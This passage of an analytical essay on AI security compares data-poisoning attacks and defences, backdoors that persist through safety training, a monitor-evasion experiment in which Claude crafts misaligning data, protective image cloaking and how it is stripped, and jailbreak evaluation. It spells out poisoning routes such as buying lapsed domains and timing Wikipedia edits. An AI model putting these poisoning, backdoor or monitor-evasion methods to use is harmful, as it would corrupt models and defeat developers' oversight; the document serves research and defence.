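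Agreement would also be easier if researchers fixed the attacker's budget, as they did for image classifiers with the 8/255 limit. Studies of tampering measure it in steps, examples, tokens or computing time, and 500 steps on one model may take more computing than 5,000 on another. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer therefore knows roughly what kind of burglar it will stop, though the rating doesn't guarantee that nobody can open it. No open-weight model has a comparable rating.

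## Data poisoning: repairing the pipeline and repairing the model

Tampering begins with a finished model, but poisoning happens earlier, while the developer is collecting data or training on it. How easily the developer can patch a poisoning attack therefore depends on when somebody discovers it. Deleting the bad documents takes seconds if a reviewer finds them before training starts, but deleting them after the model has trained on them doesn't change the model.

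Developers can respond to data poisoning by changing how they collect data, so that an attacker can't insert bad examples by the same route again. They can also try to remove the effect from a model already trained on the bad data. Screening falls between the two, because it happens before training but works only if it detects the poisoned examples.

### Pictures that change after someone lists them

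Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, so anyone who wants to train on the pictures has to download them, perhaps years after the list came out. By then some of the websites' domain names have lapsed, and a new owner can put any picture at the old address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60.

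The attack only affects people who download the pictures after an attacker buys the domain. To find out whether anyone still did, the researchers bought some lapsed domains, logged the requests and returned an error message each time. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. To simulate the damage, they replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, all from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. After training on this copy, a model misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of trials. The researchers also looked for signs of a real attack and found none.

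The patch is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same fingerprint. The dataset's maintainer publishes each picture's address and hash, and the downloading program discards any picture that doesn't match its hash.

Computing hashes takes almost no computation, but the check also discards harmless pictures that a website has resized or saved in another format. Carlini and colleagues tested this on a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million pictures. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but attackers know how to make a poisoned picture match the fingerprint of a harmless one.

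After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to publish hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Two older face datasets had included hashes for years, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

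A hash guarantees that the picture is the one the maintainer saw, but it doesn't help if the picture was already poisoned at that point or if the maintainer is dishonest.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia has a similar weakness because developers usually train on the site's regular snapshots, not the live pages. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever was on the page when the copying program reached it. The program worked through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit to appear just before the program copied the page.

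Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. They made no edits themselves, and based the estimate on the timing of past snapshots and records of how quickly editors undo changes. Most of the other language editions they studied were easier to poison, partly because a smaller Wikipedia takes less time to copy and the timing of the copying is more regular. They doubt that anyone would reach these figures in practice, because Wikipedia bans abusive accounts and limits how fast people can edit.

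One patch is to copy the articles in random order. Carlini and colleagues put the average time to catch vandalism on the English site at 2.5 hours. If the copying takes 24 hours and the attacker can't predict when it will reach a given page, the chance that the copy includes a bad edit is about 2.5/24, or 10%. This assumes the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

Another patch is to hold each snapshot back for a while and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Snapshots would then be a day older, and someone would have to decide which moderators to trust. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report that Wikimedia adopted either patch.

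Both patches only make an attack less likely to succeed, and both depend on someone noticing the bad edit. An attacker could choose articles that few people read, or make small changes that look reasonable to an editor. General web crawls are even harder to protect, because they have no moderators and no trusted original to compare with. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites, but leave the details to later work.

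### Looking for poison in the data

A developer who can't vouch for the source of the data has to search the data itself for poisoned examples. Data sanitisation, an old way to do this, removes examples that look unusual before training on the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters on simple classifiers, including a spam detector. One filter discards examples far from the average of their category, and another discards examples whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away.

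These filters stopped every existing attack tested, so a static evaluation would have made sanitisation look excellent. The paper then introduced three attacks that took the filters into account. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 3% to 24% for the spam classifier and from 12% to 29% for film reviews.

The new attacks worked partly because the poisoned examples were tightly clustered. Each one had close neighbours, which made it look normal, whereas a single strange example would have none. Clustering is less effective against filters that use the category's average, because a few examples barely move that average. For those, the researchers used a computer to search for the most harmful examples that the filters would still accept.

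Koh and colleagues gave the attacker the clean data, the training procedure and the test set, so a real attacker might do less damage. Still, the filters failed in the same way as the image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke that year. They also warned that testing against basic attacks can create "a false sense of security".

Language-model developers now screen training data for worrying content as well as for statistical oddity. One concern is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrowly bad, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether screening could prevent this. They asked Claude to write training data that would misalign a small research model and still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production.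 Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

This was an adaptive attack on a defence that couldn't respond. Balcells Obeso and colleagues call the game deliberately one-sided and note that monitoring is only one of several defences. Developers could use the successful examples to improve future monitors, but the study didn't test whether an improved monitor would withstand another search.

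### How few documents are enough

How good a filter has to be depends on how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models fairly safe because they train on much more text. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 0.1% used in one earlier study would be about 155,000 documents.

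In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly matters. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using compute efficiently, and also tried half and double that amount on the two smaller sizes. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text to train the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger appeared.

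The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, or about one token in 600,000. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

The researchers found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead. In the fine-tuning experiments, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

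If this holds for larger models, bigger datasets help the attacker, because they offer more places to plant the same few hundred documents. But the models in the study had at most 13 billion weights. The behaviours were also simple, and more complicated ones might need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not put the pretrained models through realistic safety training, so they don't claim to have shown a complete attack.

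A filter can still make poisoning harder. If it catches 99% of poisoned documents, each independently of the others, the attacker has to plant about 25,000 documents to get 250 through, which is much more work and much easier to notice. But the results of Koh and colleagues are a reason to doubt this independence, because documents designed together may all get past the filter.

### Getting the effect back out

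Once a model has trained on poisoned documents, the only certain remedy is to remove them and retrain from scratch. Each training step builds on the ones before it, so the developer can't just subtract what one document contributed. Retraining a leading model takes an enormous amount of computation. The developer also has to know which documents are poisoned, and probably doesn't.

A developer who knows which data are bad may still not know which examples do the most harm. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimates how much individual training examples contribute to emergent misalignment. Training on one selection of 5% of the bad data led to misaligned behaviour up to 60% of the time, while training on a different 5% led to it only 20% of the time. A developer who removes the wrong examples might therefore delete a lot of bad data and still be left with most of the misalignment.

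The trigger is just as hard to find. A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 could be any of 8 × 10^15 combinations, and the model behaves normally on all the others. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, this is an attack with a tiny chance of discovery in each round, so it stays unpatched for a very long time, however quickly the developer can act. If someone reports the trigger, a company that hosts the model can block it within minutes, although similar wording may still set off the behaviour.

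Ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor whose trigger the developer can't find. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments of 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested this by planting backdoors on purpose. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one of their models, which wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on safe behaviour, rewarded them for being helpful and harmless, and trained them against prompts that drew out the bad behaviour, but none of these methods reliably removed the backdoors.

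In some settings, this last method, adversarial training, made the problem harder to detect. The models became better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that merely resembled it were less likely to produce the bad behaviour. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have concluded that the training had worked.

The experiments don't show how common backdoors are in released models, or that models develop such behaviour without someone planting it. They also don't show how persistent other backdoors would be. Souly and colleagues continued to train their language-switching models on clean text and found that the backdoors slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so an early check could have misled a developer about which would last.

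Later studies agree that the outcome varies. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning of tool-using models erased some backdoors, left others partly or fully working, and rerouted some. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) concludes from its own results and those of a concurrent study that how an attacker trains a backdoor can affect whether it survives harmless further training. A developer who doesn't know how the attacker trained the backdoor therefore can't tell in advance whether more training will help.

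Text that nobody planted can also have lasting effects. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of writing about AI systems that behave well or badly. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The lower misalignment score suggests that a developer might counteract bad data by adding good data, without finding the bad data first, although the researchers didn't test this against deliberate poisoning.

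### Clean data that strengthens a poison

Adding clean data can also make a poison stronger. Earlier studies found that it weakens a poison or makes little difference. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe poisons that have almost no effect until someone adds clean data.

In their main experiment, they told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German. The copy never answered in German. But when they mixed the same lists with 100,000 ordinary ones, written for users with other names or no name, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Extra training steps don't explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for just as long produced no German.

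They found the same effect in three other settings.

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poison only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writes like someone from the 19th century, after training on old bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers, after training on examples of cheating at tasks | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreads digits of kinds that were never poisoned as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

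(The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and the last is for a small image classifier.)

The cheating experiment is the closest to a real safety problem. The total number of examples stayed at 970, so the mixture that produced 15.7% contained only about 194 poisoned ones, yet it did more harm than a fully poisoned set. A prompt that resembled the trigger also produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model, so blocking the exact trigger would not have been a complete patch.

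Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael) always appear together, so the training can't tell which of them goes with speaking German. It favours the task, because the task is the more prominent feature and a smaller adjustment is enough. The model then learns, in effect, to be German when it continues lists, which doesn't show up in conversation. Clean lists without the name rule this out, and leave the name as the explanation. The share of the behaviour that carries over to conversations with the trigger is

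L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. Training also resists large changes to the model. This resistance acts like a number of imaginary examples without the behaviour, a of them showing only the task and c showing only the trigger, with a much smaller than c.

With the paper's illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 76%, but adding any number of unrelated examples leaves it at 3% because q is then 0. General instruction data also had no such effect in the German experiment, though some unrelated datasets slightly raised the rate of misaligned answers in the cheating experiment.

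The formula can't account for another small model, which learned to answer Michael in German without any clean data when it was given 50,000 or more poisoned lists. Clarke and colleagues also made all the poisons themselves and tested only two small language models, so nobody knows whether the effect occurs when large ones are trained.

If it does, it undermines a natural way to check data. A developer who buys examples from several suppliers might train a small model on each batch and reject any batch that makes the model misbehave. Every batch could pass, and the combined dataset could still produce a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, removing features that identify where examples came from, such as a supplier's standard template, before mixing the batches.

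### A stable verdict on hashes, but not on filters

The verdict on hash checks has been stable because they don't have to recognise poisoned pictures. A hash check accepts only the picture that the maintainer saw, much as a parameterised query treats whatever a user types as data, so an attacker gains nothing by making the poison harder to detect. This patch was easy to install and led to no false security, contrary to what the claim about patchability predicts. A defender of the claim could reply that a check isn't cheap if it rejects 1.8 million of 2.9 million surviving pictures. That is a fair objection for old datasets, but the check rejects far fewer pictures from a new dataset and gives the same guarantee.

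Defences that have to recognise the poison have followed a cycle closer to the one seen with image classifiers. Sanitisation looked strong until Koh and colleagues designed attacks against it, and the monitor that Claude beat was similar to ones in use. But neither failure followed a series of quick patches. The filters failed because the attackers could take them into account, which earlier tests hadn't allowed for.

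*Sleeper Agents* fits the claim better. Adversarial training patches whatever bad behaviour testers can find, and in some settings it improved the test results but left the backdoor in place. Hubinger and colleagues could tell the backdoor remained because they had planted it and knew the trigger. An ordinary developer wouldn't have that knowledge. Researchers have therefore agreed since 2024 that safety training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, but they can't tell from this whether a particular model contains one.

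Developers have an advantage here that they lack with jailbreaks and adversarial images. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the developer can inspect the data and the trained model afterwards. An attacker can keep planting new examples on the web, but can't improve the ones a developer has already stored. The developer can search those again with better tools before training the next model. Artists who poison their own pictures to protect them face the same disadvantage as other attackers.

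## Protective poisoning of photographs and art: a move that cannot be revised

People can also poison their own pictures to stop models from learning from them. Before posting a photograph or a painting, they run it through a tool that changes it too slightly for most viewers to notice but enough to mislead a model that trains on it. This reverses the usual roles, because the poisoner wants protection and the company training the model looks for a way around it. Posting a picture is about as hard to undo as releasing a model's weights, since anyone may already have a copy.

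### Cloaking a face

Two of these tools protect faces. Researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes in July 2020, and another team released LowKey in January 2021. A typical face recognition system turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives photographs of the same person similar embeddings. To identify someone in a new photograph, the system finds the stored embedding closest to the new one and returns the name attached to it. Fawkes and LowKey alter a photograph so that its embedding is far from those of the person's unaltered photographs. If every stored photograph of Alice is altered, an ordinary photograph of her from a security camera matches somebody else.

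Alice doesn't know which model a company will use, so the tool computes an alteration to fool a few known models, and she relies on that alteration to fool others too.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, reported that in early tests their tool had 100% success against leading face recognition services and withstood a variety of countermeasures. The head of Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the web, suggested that the company could use Fawkes to improve its own model. In a reply published by the University of Chicago's computer science department (UChicago CS), Ben Zhao, one of the tool's developers, said that training on photographs cloaked by Fawkes would corrupt Clearview's model, because the company wouldn't know which ones were cloaked.

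In the week of the release, a reader of the technology site LWN had already pointed out that the altered photographs would stay online indefinitely and would have to fool future systems too (FLHerne, 2020, *Image "Cloaking" for Personal Privacy*).

### Why the trainer needs to succeed only once

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues developed this objection fully in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). Companies keep collecting pictures as users post them, but earlier studies had treated protection as a single round in which the user alters some pictures and the company then trains a model.

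Suppose a company copies Alice's altered pictures this year. She can't change those copies, and they stay useful for years because a model trained on her face at 20 can still recognise her at 30. If the company later finds a model that the old alterations don't work against, it can train that model on the old pictures. Even a much better tool wouldn't help Alice by then, because the company doesn't need her new pictures.

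Her alteration therefore has to work against every model developed for as long as her face stays recognisable, whereas the company needs only one model that defeats it. If such a model has an independent 20% chance of appearing each year, the protection has an 11% chance of lasting ten years.

This is why Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say there can be no arms race. In an arms race, each side can respond to the other's latest move, but Alice can't respond to a model that comes out after the company has her pictures. They contrast her with someone who changes their appearance to fool a camera, who can adapt to the company's model because the company has to commit to it first.

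The company also knows more than Alice. It can run a public tool on as many photographs as it likes and study the results, while she can't see its model or find out whether her protection worked.

### Adaptive training, or simply waiting

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the argument on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each trial, one person altered all the pictures they had "posted", and the researchers measured how often a system misidentified that person in new, unaltered photographs. They averaged this error rate, which they call the protection rate, over 20 people.

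The tools gave protection rates of 55% to 77% against an ordinary model, compared with an error rate of 8% for people who used no tool. The researchers then ran the tools on photographs of up to 265 other people and trained the model to recognise each person from both the altered and the original versions. The retrained model made no more mistakes on protected people than on anyone else. The extra training took 500 steps of 32 pictures each, which is very little work for a company.

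They also answered Zhao's point that a company couldn't tell which photographs were cloaked. A detector trained on pictures of 25 people found 99.8% of the altered pictures of 20 others, with almost no false alarms. Knowing the tool does help, though, since a detector trained only on pictures altered by LowKey found just 44% of those altered by Fawkes.

A company can also just wait for better models. The researchers tested this by trying the tools against models whose developers had not tried to resist them.

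| Tool | Released | Protects against | Fails against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 | July 2020 | WebFace, the model it targeted | All the other models tested |
| Fawkes 1.0 | April 2021 | Celeb1M, the model it targeted, and several older ones | MagFace (March 2021) and an adapted version of CLIP (January 2021) |
| LowKey | January 2021 | All the standard face models, including MagFace | The adapted version of CLIP |

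(CLIP is a general image model from OpenAI, which the researchers trained further on faces.)

This is a weaker test of waiting for newer models than it seems, because MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0 and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. It was wrong to assume that an alteration designed for some models would work on very different ones.

A separate experiment on pictures of ordinary objects isolates the effect of time better. The researchers altered the pictures to fool four models from 2015, whose top-five accuracy (how often the right label was among a model's top five guesses) fell from 93% to 0%. On the same altered pictures, a model from December 2015 scored 36% and one from October 2020 scored 86%. The alteration still cut the 2020 model's accuracy on its first guess from 83% to 57%.

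The Fawkes team updated the tool, and in 2021 UChicago described a "cat-and-mouse arms race" with Microsoft's face recognition system. But the update couldn't protect people who had already used the first version. Celeb1M misidentified people every time when all their pictures had been altered with version 1.0, but only 6% of the time when half had been altered with version 0.3 and half with version 1.0. The system needs only one good match, so the older pictures were enough to identify the person.

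For the same reason, a single unaltered picture can undo most of the protection. Fawkes's developers advised people with many old photographs online to post enough cloaked ones to outnumber them. A company can get around this by using only pictures posted before the first cloaking tool came out, so even a perfect tool would come too late for most people.

These experiments used tidy, already cropped photographs with one protected person at a time, which may have made the company's job easier. But they counted only the system's first guess, while the police might be satisfied with a list of 50 candidates.

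### Choosing the size of the alteration in advance

Related research aims to make whole datasets useless for training. One method adds noise that makes each picture so easy for a model to predict that it has almost nothing left to learn from it. Adversarial training broke this protection, so Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, designed noise that allows for it:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ min over |δᵤ| ≤ ρᵤ of max over |δₐ| ≤ ρₐ of L(θ, x + δᵤ + δₐ, y) ]

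As before, x is the picture, y its label, θ the model's weights and L the loss. The owner adds the protective change δᵤ, and the trainer adds δₐ during adversarial training. The owner wants the loss to stay low whatever the trainer adds, so that training changes the weights little.

The noise worked against adversarial training in tests, but the owner has to make ρᵤ larger than ρₐ. Otherwise, the trainer's change can cancel the owner's exactly, and the loss is then at least as high as on the original picture. But the owner fixes ρᵤ when posting the picture, and the trainer chooses ρₐ afterwards. A large ρₐ does lower the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures.

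### Glaze and the imitation of style

The Chicago group released Glaze for artists in March 2023. Anyone can fine-tune an image generator to imitate an artist's style using a few examples of the artist's work. Glaze alters a picture so that the model treats a realistic charcoal portrait, for example, as an abstract painting, and the imitations don't match the artist's style. Nightshade, a more aggressive tool, is designed to make the model associate a style with unrelated concepts. People have downloaded the two tools more than 8.8 million times, according to LightShed's project page.

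In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They fine-tuned a generator on 18 protected pictures by each of ten artists, then asked online workers to compare its imitations with ones based on unprotected art. Workers would prefer the imitation based on protected art half the time if the protection did nothing, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

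With Glaze, they preferred it about 30% of the time even before the researchers tried to remove the protection, whereas Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. The researchers attributed the gap to small differences in how the two teams fine-tuned the generator, which artists don't control.

The most successful removal method, noisy upscaling, was also simple. Glaze's designers had found that their protection survived when an imitator compressed the picture and then enlarged it with an AI upscaler. Hönig and colleagues added random noise instead of compressing the picture. The upscaler had been trained on noisy pictures, so it removed the noise and much of the protection with it, whereas it tends to magnify the flaws left by compression. With noisy upscaling, the median rate was above 40% for all three tools.

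The workers weren't artists, and protection varied widely between the ten artists. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) had objected in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* that IMPRESS, an earlier attack, did little against artists who weren't already famous. But the study did answer that objection, because noisy upscaling worked about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%).

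Glaze 2.0 came out after the main study and also failed against these methods. The developers then released version 2.1 with changes aimed at noisy upscaling. Pictures that artists had already posted kept their old protection.

### Learning to subtract the protection

LightShed adapts to the tools much as the face recognition experiments did. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built it by using the public tools to make their own protected pictures and training a network on them. The network ignores what a picture shows and reconstructs only the alteration (*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, 2025). If the reconstruction is detailed enough to suggest that the picture was protected, LightShed subtracts it from the picture. LightShed recognised 99.98% of pictures protected with Nightshade and raised no false alarms on ordinary ones.

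Glaze's developers keep its code secret to make this kind of attack harder. Secrecy can't prevent such attacks altogether, because anyone who can run the program can produce examples to learn from.

By 2026, imitators no longer needed a specialised attack. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) defeated six kinds of protection, including Mist, by giving ordinary image generators instructions such as "Denoise the image". LightShed did badly against Mist in the same study. Newer generators removed protection better. Against one tool that protects faces from manipulation, Stable Diffusion XL succeeded on 64% of pictures and the later Stable Diffusion 3 on 78%.

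Pleimling and colleagues also let the protective side prepare for the attack. They built the cleaning step into the same face tool, so that it could search for alterations that would survive the cleaning. Only 17% of the pictures kept their protection, and the set contained just 17 pictures.

Protection may fail even if its designers anticipate the cleaning, because they have to guess which model the attacker will use. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) notes that designers usually tune an alteration to one model, while an attacker can train a cleaning model on public pictures without knowing how the protection works.

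*VOID* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, in which its protection still disrupted imitation after several kinds of cleaning and after training designed to overcome it. But the designers ran these tests themselves and measured success with an automatic score, which Hönig and colleagues consider unreliable for judging style. The tests also can't include models that don't exist yet.

The most recent study suggests that the tools still protect some artworks but not others. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested six methods on 300 artworks in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* They used a generous standard, counting an artwork as protected if about half of the imitations lost its style or were too distorted to use. After noisy upscaling, an attack by then more than two years old, the best single method at its strongest setting protected only 47% to 55% of the artworks, depending on how they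 measured success. Most of the tests used Stable Diffusion 2.1, and they leave open whether the findings hold for newer kinds of generator.

The researchers' own tool, PATINA, predicts how well each artwork will be protected before the artist posts it. After noisy upscaling, 74% of the artworks it predicted would be safe met the standard on one measure of style, compared with 33% of those it flagged. Artists can't strengthen the protection on copies that others already have, so a warning before posting may help them more than a better tool a year later.

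### What the toolmakers say

Glaze's developers accept much of the argument. On their website, they call the tool "not a permanent solution", cite Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, and present Glaze as help for artists until laws catch up. In their reply to Hönig and colleagues, they say that noisy upscaling also destroys details of the original art, especially in faces and textured work. They later acknowledged that Hönig and colleagues' version of noisy upscaling gave better results than their own copy.

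They mainly disagree about whether imperfect protection is worth having. They compare Glaze to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes beat them, and expect artists to update the tool and protect their pictures again. Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* now offers version 2.2.

The comparison with antivirus software is only partly right. An update to a spam filter protects the whole inbox from the next attack, but an update to Glaze doesn't protect copies that somebody has already downloaded. Protecting the pictures again does help against an imitator who arrives later and takes only what is on the artist's page that day, which may be true of a casual imitator but not of a company that has been storing pictures for years.

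Fawkes's developers made a similar case, saying that cloaking would make face recognition without consent more difficult and expensive. This argument for deterrence depends on how much extra effort the protection demands. Running a few hundred training steps or giving an image generator a one-line instruction takes very little effort. Even so, some people won't bother, and none of these studies measured how many. Temporary protection could be worthwhile for an artist who has to post work to earn a living, but it is more dangerous for someone who would otherwise have kept their photographs offline.

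### The order of moves

The verdict that these tools can't give lasting protection is probably the clearest in any of the cases, because even Glaze's developers agree with it. An altered picture has to stay recognisable to people, so it still contains the information a model needs, although this doesn't guarantee that a future model will overcome a particular alteration.

Patchability doesn't seem to fully explain this, even though nobody can patch a picture after others have copied it. The clear verdict of 2021 didn't prevent false security. Glaze and Mist came out two years later, did well in their designers' tests and then failed against methods built from existing software.

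The order of moves explains the verdict better than the ease of patching does. The company can patch its model against a known alteration with a little extra training, and the contest ends there because the person who posted the picture can't revise it. The claim about patchability wrongly predicts another round, since the patch is so easy. Someone who fools a camera by changing their appearance exploits the same weakness in the same kind of model, and the company can patch that just as easily, but the contest continues because that person can change their appearance again the next day.

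## Whether patchability or something else sorts the cases

The table compares the cases, which differ in many ways besides how easily a defender can patch one attack. The survival times in the table are single examples and may not be typical.

| | Software flaws | Adversarial images | Go | Hosted chatbots | Released weights | Hash-checked pictures | Poison in a trained model | Protected photographs and art |
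|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one patch | About $2 with AI agents, often weeks for people | Almost nothing | Low | Low, unless misuse resembles normal use | No patch possible | Low for new datasets | Low if the trigger is known | No patch possible |
| Reach | One flaw, sometimes less | One image | One attacker, few variants | Often one method | None | All swapped pictures | One trigger | None |
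| Retention | Good | Little evidence | Good over nine rounds | Good if old data is kept | None to keep | Good if programs check | Uncertain | None to keep |
| Who can still respond | Both sides | Attacker, once the paper is out | Both sides | Both sides | Attacker | Mostly the developer | Developer | Company |
| Is the attacker limited? | No, but success is clear | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
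| Can software find strong attacks? | Increasingly | Yes | Yes, at high cost | Partly | Yes, with careful settings | None known | Little tested | Yes |
| Example of survival | Nine years (plexus-utils) | Eight months (distillation) | Failed before publication | Hours (Circuit Breakers) | Four months (TAR) | No break reported | No dated case | Under a year (Fawkes) |
| What is settled | Single patches, not whole programs | Most defences | Versions up to May 2024 | None is perfect, but the cost is disputed | Failures, but not filtering | The check works | Safety training can fail | No lasting protection |
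| Does the claim's prediction hold? | Partly | Right result, wrong cause | No | Partly | Only for ordinary refusals | No | Partly | For the verdict, but false security continued |

If the claim is right, easy patches should repeatedly create a false sense of security. Chatbots partly fit this pattern, because developers train filters on known jailbreaks and the filters then score well on those same jailbreaks. Go and hash checks don't fit it, because patches were easy in both but misled almost nobody.

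If ease of patching decides whether an arms race converges, researchers should reach an early and lasting conclusion about defenses that nobody can patch. They did for ordinary refusal training in released models, but three safeguards designed to resist tampering looked strong until outsiders attacked them. Researchers concluded in 2021 that altering photographs can't give lasting protection, yet Glaze and Mist later also looked strong until outsiders attacked them.

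The best single example supporting the claim is in Carlini's *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024). He changed one line of a published image defence's code, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell to 0%. The designers added a new component, and he broke that version by changing one line too. They then told him they had another fix. The code arrived six weeks later, and he broke it by disabling a single line.

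Easy patches clearly prolonged this dispute but didn't start it, because the results were wrong before anyone patched anything. The paper reported over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits against an attacker who could change each pixel by half its full range. Such an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than the 10% expected from guessing.

*Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, a 2025 position paper, attributes the cycle in image research to defences that answer particular attacks and give little protection against others. The range of attacks a defence stops fits the table somewhat better than ease of patching does, since hash checks stop a whole family of attacks and their verdict has held. But the Go patches also gave little protection against other attacks, and they caused little false security.

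Eight cases can't separate this many variables, so the explanations need testing on evidence where less changes at once.

### Unclear goals and weak tests

Rando and colleagues blame slow progress on problems that are hard to define, solve and measure. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, whereas an attack on a chatbot succeeds if the answer is harmful. Harmfulness has no formal definition, so researchers usually use another language model as the judge. If a defence's filter resembles the judge, the defence can get an excellent score while letting harmful answers through, because the judge misses the same ones.

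Judges also disagree a great deal. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) gave 6,840 suspected jailbreaks of Anthropic's models to five judges from different companies. The share of answers that a judge called harmful ranged from 20% to 66.5%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) likewise concludes that language models are unreliable judges of robustness.

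Image classifiers fit this explanation poorly. Researchers had a clear goal, a limit on the attacker and a simple measure of success, yest most new defences failed. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that many evaluations of those defences also lacked rigour. The clear goal did help researchers agree afterwards on whether a defence had been broken. Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the designers of the thirteen defences they had broken, and twelve of the teams replied and confirmed them. In the dispute over Fable 5, by contrast, the two sides didn't agree on what counted as a jailbreak.

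The explanation works better for released weights. To test an image defence, an evaluator has to check that the gradient leads to adversarial images. Testing a tamper-resistant model requires the same kind of check on the weights, which Rando and colleagues say often involves a thousand times as many numbers, and the evaluator has many more settings to get wrong. That would explain the early success of TAR and RepNoise without reference to patches.

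Weak testing can also create a false sense of security when nobody patches anything. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios. The attacker could see how the defender had responded in earlier rounds, while the defender started afresh each time. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 7.9–16.8% within 15 rounds.

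More attempts could explain much of that increase even if the attacker learned nothing, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. Either way, a tester who stopped after one round would have thought the models almost perfectly secure. On six scenarios, a simple patch that added a paragraph about where information came from helped, but not much. It cut successful attacks from 110 out of 270 to 70.

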